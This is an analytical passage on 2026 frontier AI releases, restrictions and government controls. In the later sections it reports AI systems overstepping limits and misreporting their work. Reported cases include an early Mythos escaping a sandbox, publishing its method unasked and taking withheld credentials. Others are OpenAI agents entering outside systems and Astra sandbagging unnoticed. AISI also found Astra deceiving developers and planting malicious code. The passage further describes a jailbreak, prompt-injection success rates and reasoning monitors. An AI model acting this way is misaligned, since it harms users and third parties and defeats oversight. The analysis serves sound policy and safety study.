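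A US government order took both models offline for part of June. When they returned, Anthropic kept separate public and restricted versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same split for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. By October, Anthropic had merged Project Glasswing with a separate program for security professionals into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Restricted access, which began as an exception for one model, had become part of how the company normally sold its best models.

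### Publicity and real capability

Many security specialists suspected that Anthropic was advertising. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Skeptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had been released without catastrophe.

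Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and separated two skills that people often confused. For one of these, writing exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some comparisons had shown the two models as equal because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or because both models scored close to the maximum.

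Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organizations were also searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which other AI tools had already searched, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than those tools. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

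Schneier may therefore be right about finding flaws, but the case for withholding Mythos Preview also depended on its ability to write exploits. This was the model's clearest advantage, and attackers need exploits to do damage. Defenders benefit from exploits too, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves time on false alarms, but they can patch many flaws without one. And if cheaper models could already find many flaws, defenders lost less by waiting for Mythos Preview, because they could start searching with those models.

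VulnCheck offered another reason to doubt the danger. Attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. This is weak evidence either way, because defenders knew about these flaws and had often repaired them. The number would be low if the flaws were never useful to attackers, but also if the project worked.

The publicity was valuable to Anthropic, and a shortage of computing power may also have mattered. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra, because it expected very high demand and did not know whether it would have the capacity. It might have struggled to offer Mythos Preview to the general public in April. But Anthropic also chose partners by who they were and restricted what they could do with the model, which suggests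 it was concerned about misuse. AISI's results and Epoch AI's index make it hard to argue that the danger was invented.

### Who got to defend themselves

The launch partners included several of the richest companies in the world, which already had large security teams. A regional hospital or a small software firm had no way to get access. Anthropic wrote on June 2 that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organizations had access at the time.

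There is a reasonable case for starting with large suppliers. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its newer partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. Each additional partner also gives thieves another way to reach the model.

But a hospital benefits from a Windows patch only after installing it, and the patch doesn't fix a small organization's own software or badly configured network. Installing updates quickly matters more once models like Mythos spread. According to Axios, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. The organizations slowest to install updates are often those with the fewest staff, and they were the least likely to be on Anthropic's list. OpenAI's identity checks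 addressed this problem better than Project Glasswing did, at least for models whose misuse would do limited damage.

### The argument against delay

*Beware delaying public deployment* warns of a gap between insiders and the public, and one did open in this case. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, which was 105 days before the public got Fable 5. The essay's condition for supporting delay includes slowing internal use, which Anthropic did not do. Its staff used the model extensively in their daily work, including AI research.

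That use carried its own risks. Anthropic reported that testers had asked an early version to escape from a closed computer environment and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Early versions also obtained passwords and other credentials that staff had deliberately kept from them. Withholding the model from customers did not prevent such incidents. Anthropic said it had seen the severe incidents only in early versions, before some of its most effective training.

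The essay's other main concern, that the public learns too late and then faces one large jump, applies less here. Anthropic published its test results on April 7, gave AISI access, and let dozens of outside organizations work with the model, so people knew roughly what was coming two months before they could buy it. Customers had also moved to Opus 4.8 by June, so the step up to Fable 5 was smaller than it would have been from Opus 4.6.

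Ordinary customers lost something in those 63 days, because Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at programming and research, and most people who wanted it for that had no interest in hacking. Nobody has measured this loss. Fable 5's design suggests that Anthropic could have reduced it by using crude filters to send every doubtful request to an older model, and selling Mythos Preview's other abilities while it worked on better filters. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have built even crude filters by April that would withstand determined attackers. It had known about the model's hacking ability for only a few weeks, and said it had spent the following months strengthening the safeguards.

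## US government control over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Within three months of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, President Trump had ordered a review process for such models, his Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI was letting officials approve the first customers for its next model. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, point out that this was a sharp turn for an administration that, on its first day in office, had rescinded a requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government.

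### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model".

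The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask officials whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. For Mythos Preview, the 30 days would have ended before Project Glasswing began, two months before Fable 5 went on public sale.

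The order's section on new models authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the order left departments' existing powers under other laws intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

Trump had been due to sign a nearly identical order on May 21, but canceled the ceremony hours beforehand. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, Trump's former lead adviser on AI, all spoke to him shortly before he canceled, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump said publicly that he canceled because he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. The May draft also ruled out mandatory licensing, but it gave the government up to 90 days with a model instead of the signed order's 30 (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

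Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sean Cooksey of BGR called the shorter period a minor win for the industry, but said companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less filtered Mythos 5 on June 9. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection. A person close to the company said in a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

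Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak that got past some of Fable 5's filters. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day and added that other companies' models worried him too. Axios reported that at least five other companies had also called senior officials by Friday morning.

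Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unexplained "national security threat". Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and left the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

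### How a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement applied "until further notice", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

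Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Lutnick's order therefore covered a French customer in Chicago as well as one in Paris, and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, including some who might have been needed to fix the problem. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access.

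R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that people can easily disguise their location online, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad. So the order cut off millions of people who posed no threat, and if it had left Americans with access, a determined foreign agency could probably have got around it.

The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A model's weights are technology, but they stay on the company's computers when a customer uses the model. The bureau had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and had written in 2016 that potential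 access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government might reply that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on the answers, so access might gradually transfer the technology. It might also argue that an answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein raises this second argument and considers the legal authority at least plausible on its face. But the argument would only justify controlling dangerous answers, and a ban on every foreign user also blocks harmless requests, such as someone in Toronto asking for help with a spreadsheet. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky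 legal ground".

The administration had also weakened its own position in May 2025 by rescinding a Biden-era rule that had put some model weights on the export-control list. The rule would have given officials a published category to start from, though it would not have settled the question of remote access.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Officials and people close to them gave several reasons for the order. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The next day, Sacks made the administration's case in public. He wrote that a trusted partner had shown how to get past the barrier between Fable 5 and the hacking abilities of Mythos, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly".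 According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the news outlet Semafor also heard that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

Anthropic's list of partners had already weakened the administration's trust in the company. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it ended such a company's access soon after the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

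This history helps explain why Lutnick's order covered Mythos 5. The jailbreak was a poor reason to shut down that model, because the model had no cybersecurity filters to get past and only vetted organizations could use it. Doubts about who those organizations were are a more plausible motive, though the government could have asked Anthropic to remove the ones it distrusted, as it had done before.

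Anthropic responded on the evening of June 12 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It wrote that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It said a demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no company could release a new model. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic.

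Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its first statement had not mentioned that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration.

If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but the government published nothing to contradict them. Officials may have reasoned that a small gap in the filters suggested bigger ones, but Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that the filters were imperfect, and the filters on its rivals' models were imperfect too.

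### What each side gave up

On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he kept the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

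Anthropic agreed to add a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

The government dropped its license requirement and apparently a larger demand too. According to press reports during the talks, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which experts consider impossible. They eventually accepted a filter against one technique. The Commerce Department had shut the model down because of its safeguards. Yet according to Anthropic, researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, agreed that both the old and the new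 safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that his letter contained no criteria for restoring the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of the commitments stayed private.

The episode probably made Fable 5 only slightly safer, since the new filter blocked something that weaker models did freely. Early access to later models was more useful to the government because it would let officials object before a launch.

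Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability but probably high on ease of discovery, since it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code. Even a rough scale would have given both sides something more specific to discuss on June 12 than whether the threat was "serious", but this one needs outside scrutiny because the company designing it had just lost the argument.

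### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, which it had been showing to the government for about a month. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the models first to a small group of government-approved partners. On June 24 Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

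The preview began on June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. About 20 companies got access. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI described the process more mildly to Roytburg and Nolan, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

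In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this process the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from ordinary users, security teams and foreign partners. OpenAI said it was complying because that looked like the quickest route to a wide release.

In OpenAI's tests, Sol came near Mythos Preview but stayed below the company's "Critical" threshold. Sol matched Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. These results gave the government a fair reason to look closely at Sol. The case for restricting Terra and Luna was weaker, because OpenAI described Terra as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, and Luna as a cheaper model in the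 same family. Both did, however, improve at hacking when they had more time to reason.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". All three models went on general release on July 9, after 13 days.

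The official was right about the law, but a company behaves as if it needs permission when it lets the government approve its customers, waits for more government tests and launches two days after the reported go-ahead.

### Invitation, request and order

| | Invitation: the June framework | Request: GPT-5.6 | Order: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None; a developer can decline | None | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties |
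| Published criteria | None; the test and threshold are classified | None | None that a developer could check a model against |
| Speed | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model | General release 13 days after the preview began | Took effect at once; lasted 18 days |
| Right of appeal | None; the executive order creates no rights that a court can enforce | None, though OpenAI could have refused | No hearing first; Anthropic could apply for a license |

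The threat of another order makes the invitation and the request harder to refuse. OpenAI received its request while both of Anthropic's models were offline. In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A developer that declines the invitation therefore risks an order, and it can't estimate that risk because it doesn't know what would trigger one.

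An order can be challenged in public. A company called Legion LegalTech sued over the Fable 5 controls on June 23, a week before Lutnick lifted them. A court would have had much less to examine in OpenAI's preview, because the company's agreement to it was officially voluntary.

### Were the interventions justified?

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview clearly helped bring about these controls, and by its own account the company worked with the government on the approach behind the June executive order. Days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. Sacks used this record against Anthropic, arguing that it could hardly call a jailbreak trivial after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

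The warnings were a good reason for someone outside the company to check the model before it went on sale. But they don't explain why the government raised no objection before the launch and then, three days after it, demanded that the company withdraw the model within 90 minutes. If officials had doubts about the filters, they should have raised them during the weeks of testing before the launch.

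Another risk is that developers learn to say less about what their models can do. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, and Anthropic had done more than anyone to publicize that bar. The GPT-5.6 preview is somewhat reassuring because officials had seen the model's abilities for themselves, so OpenAI could not have avoided attention by saying less about them. Independent testing gives developers less reason to stay quiet, provided the government tests every company's models.

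The charge of arbitrariness is strong. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He said it rested on the government's assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but the department released no such assessment. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had judged other models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. A published rule would normally settle these matters in advance.

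It is harder to tell how much politics mattered. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its models and labeling the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was challenging in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the controls.

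The restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that Anthropic's politics were not the whole explanation, since Altman was on much better terms with Trump. The government still treated OpenAI more gently, making a request instead of issuing an order, and the model was widely released within two weeks. This may be partly because OpenAI's model was not yet on sale and OpenAI agreed to what officials asked, while Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's bad relations with the government more likely affected how quickly and harshly officials acted than whether they worried about such models.

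Critics also warned that the interventions would help foreign rivals. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that anything that stopped AI development would leave the United States behind, and that criminals do not care about export rules. Delays of 13 and 18 days probably gave Chinese developers little time to catch up, but they showed foreign customers that they could lose access to an American model in an evening, and that effect could last longer. Spencer Fane's lawyers advised companies to consider requiring suppliers to have a substitute ready. Nobody has published evidence of how many customers switched to Chinese or other models.

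### The framework that nobody published

The administration finished its review framework by the executive order's 60-day deadline at the start of August but chose not to publish it. Trump's order classified the hacking test and its threshold, but not the framework as a whole. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

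On August 4, officials went through the safety framework with leading AI companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that smaller developers and the public still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

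There is a reasonable argument for keeping the test itself secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on known questions and a detailed list of dangerous skills might help an attacker. That argument doesn't justify secrecy about how long a review lasts, how officials choose trusted partners, or how a company can dispute a decision. Trusted partners get a valuable product before their competitors do, so how the government helps choose them affects competition as well as security.

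Secrecy also favors the companies that took part in the discussions, because they can plan a launch around the rules. Under the executive order, any other developer can ask whether its model is covered, but it must approach the government about a product it has not yet released.

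## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after officials took leading AI companies through that framework, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It released the model 27 days later as GPT-6 Astra. Much of the worry about GPT-6 Astra was that criminals might use it to break into computers. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI abandoned the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was too likely to exceed an honest user's instructions and then misreport what it had done.

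### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

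OpenAI made the August 7 announcement after only a few days of tests, but by September 1 it had enough evidence to confirm the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI suspected that some of the test material had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. On that version, Astra took control far more often than Sol while writing much less text, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control.

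This was an advance on June, when Sol found pieces of a browser attack but did not assemble a complete one. But the published examples cover only one browser and one operating system, and the definition requires "many" systems. OpenAI either read its threshold cautiously or kept further evidence private. The rating publicized Astra's power, but it also required the company to put expensive protections around the model during development.

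### What OpenAI paused

In July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems without being asked, and the company took a week to notice. OpenAI was therefore already slowing down when it got Astra's results. Most of the work it paused was reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Paused work | When it stopped and resumed |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release | Stopped for two weeks after the July incident |
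| The largest planned training run | Resumed on August 28 |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Stopped from August 7; a significant number of jobs were still waiting on August 18 |
| Some small experimental runs | Still waiting on September 1 |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI's policy had committed it to doing so at the Critical level, whereas Anthropic's policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview. In OpenAI's case, a rule the company had written in advance did disrupt its development, although it also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

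OpenAI moved risky work into isolated environments with restricted internet access and encrypted its saved copies of Astra. New versions had to pass tests of their behavior before employees could use them widely. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, such as those for running code. Detectors checked the model's internal activity and passed anything suspicious to slower systems that examined the model's reasoning and actions.

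OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after being flagged, longer than Mythos had needed to write a working exploit. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, which suggests that OpenAI was doing more than improving its image.

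### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3 and planned to extend access to all paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. The released version helped with defensive work such as reviewing code but refused to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

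OpenAI gave a small group of testers the full hacking functions. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI would not name them. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, its program for vetted defenders. The arrangement closely resembled Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

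In tests with requests designed to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker programs wrote the company's fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models. But half of those prompts came from a program that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so the model's refusals did not depend only on training against the same program.

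A failure rate of 8.5% is still high when an attacker is determined. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time. The released model also had filters that checked requests, which the tests left out, and OpenAI made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky. These measures make repeated attempts harder, but the refusal rate alone would not have justified a public release.

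Criminals can also misuse a model through somebody else's account by hiding instructions in a web page or file that an honest user's agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) will read. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 such attacks. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for Sol.

### Tests of what the model does by itself

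OpenAI also had to guard against Astra hacking something when no user wanted it to. Filters on criminal requests do not address this danger, so the company tested whether the model stayed within limits. The table shows results from tests run without the released models' safeguards.

| Behavior in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
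| Tried to get around other warnings and barriers | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the test's own infrastructure when the assigned hacking task was extremely hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained the model to pass them. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees.

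But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this text for signs of trouble. Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to do badly on a test without being noticed, it succeeded. OpenAI stressed that this happened mostly when the model was instructed to do it. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects that some of the behavior OpenAI counted as better alignment may really be a warning sign. Good scores are less reassuring if a model can recognize a test and conceal its reasons for passing. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable.

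On September 28, AISI, the British testing body, published simulation results that count against the optimistic reading. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but AISI's Robert Kirk pointed out that it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI and AISI tested different situations, so both sets of results could be correct. Together they suggest that Astra's improvement was narrower than OpenAI's table implies.

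### What 27 days of delay bought

It is unclear how long OpenAI delayed Astra. The company had not announced a launch date, and a spokesperson told Forlini only that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after the July incident. Some of the delay therefore came before August 7, and some of the 27 days that followed might have passed before launch anyway.

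The clearest gain from the delay was better security inside OpenAI. The delay also gave the company time to test its defenses against misuse and confirm the Critical rating. It probably contributed less to the model's good behavior, which OpenAI attributed to several long-running projects, including changes to the earliest stage of training. Those must have started well before August.

OpenAI planned only a few days between giving its first customers access and general release, so the delay itself gave defenders little advantage. By comparison, Project Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for 63 days before the public got Fable 5. Any longer head start for defenders depended on the filters that blocked exploit writing for everyone else.

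A delay this short can be worthwhile even if it reduces harm only modestly. If a month of use is worth 10 units and the expected harm from misuse is 50, waiting 27 days loses about 9 units of benefit, so the delay is worthwhile if the extra safeguards remove more than 18% of that harm. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a few weeks of testing were probably justified for a model that could break into well-defended systems. They don't show whether a longer delay would have been better.

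OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to wait longer. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative from Anthropic. OpenAI had also been releasing models more slowly than its rivals, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It priced Astra the same as Anthropic's Fable 5, and Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the model OpenAI's competitor to Fable. OpenAI also saw defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. At the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually see Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

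Two days before release, OpenAI confirmed in a single post that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient. It published the system card on launch day. Anyone who had not tested the model for OpenAI had almost no time to examine the case for release beforehand. The timing of the launch doesn't prove that OpenAI rushed, since a company that simply finished its safeguards at the end of August would have launched at about the same time.

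### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due to power ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar." *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorized and at reporting what it had done. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026), Jain explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior.

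It is useful for an agent to try another method when a program crashes, but the same persistence is dangerous when the obstacle is a missing permission. If the agent then leaves the unauthorized step out of its report, the user can't repair the damage or learn that the agent needs closer supervision.

The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra would arise even with honest customers, so OpenAI did not have to estimate how many criminals would want the model or whether they could use something else. Vetting customers, which had let OpenAI release GPT-6 Astra with its hacking functions restricted, would not have solved this problem, since the most trusted customers might give the agent the widest access.

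OpenAI's incentives were different too. Misuse mostly harms third parties, but an agent that deletes the wrong files or makes an unapproved purchase harms the customer who pays for it, so a company has an ordinary business reason not to sell it. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI acted against its own interests than a decision to withhold a dangerous model that customers would have liked. But this incentive doesn't cover all the harm an agent can do, because some of it falls on outsiders.

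The week before the cancellation, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing several cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. According to Jackson, it had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that agents had reached government medical data. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but the condition included no test or date. Unlike the cancellation, which kept one model from customers, the pause restricted OpenAI's own work on stronger models.

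The timing of the cancellation is mixed evidence about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful for publicity, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But Brockman was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day, and the industry's leaders were calling for a slowdown, so visible caution had political value. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. The day before the conference, AISI reported unauthorized attacks by GPT-6 Astra. On the day of the conference, OpenAI promoted more independent agents that run on the same model, adding an appendix to its system card about "dots", which are always on.

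### How GPT-6.2 Astra met the bar

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and two and a half to seven weeks after that model would have come out. OpenAI had said it would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions while it worked on the faults.

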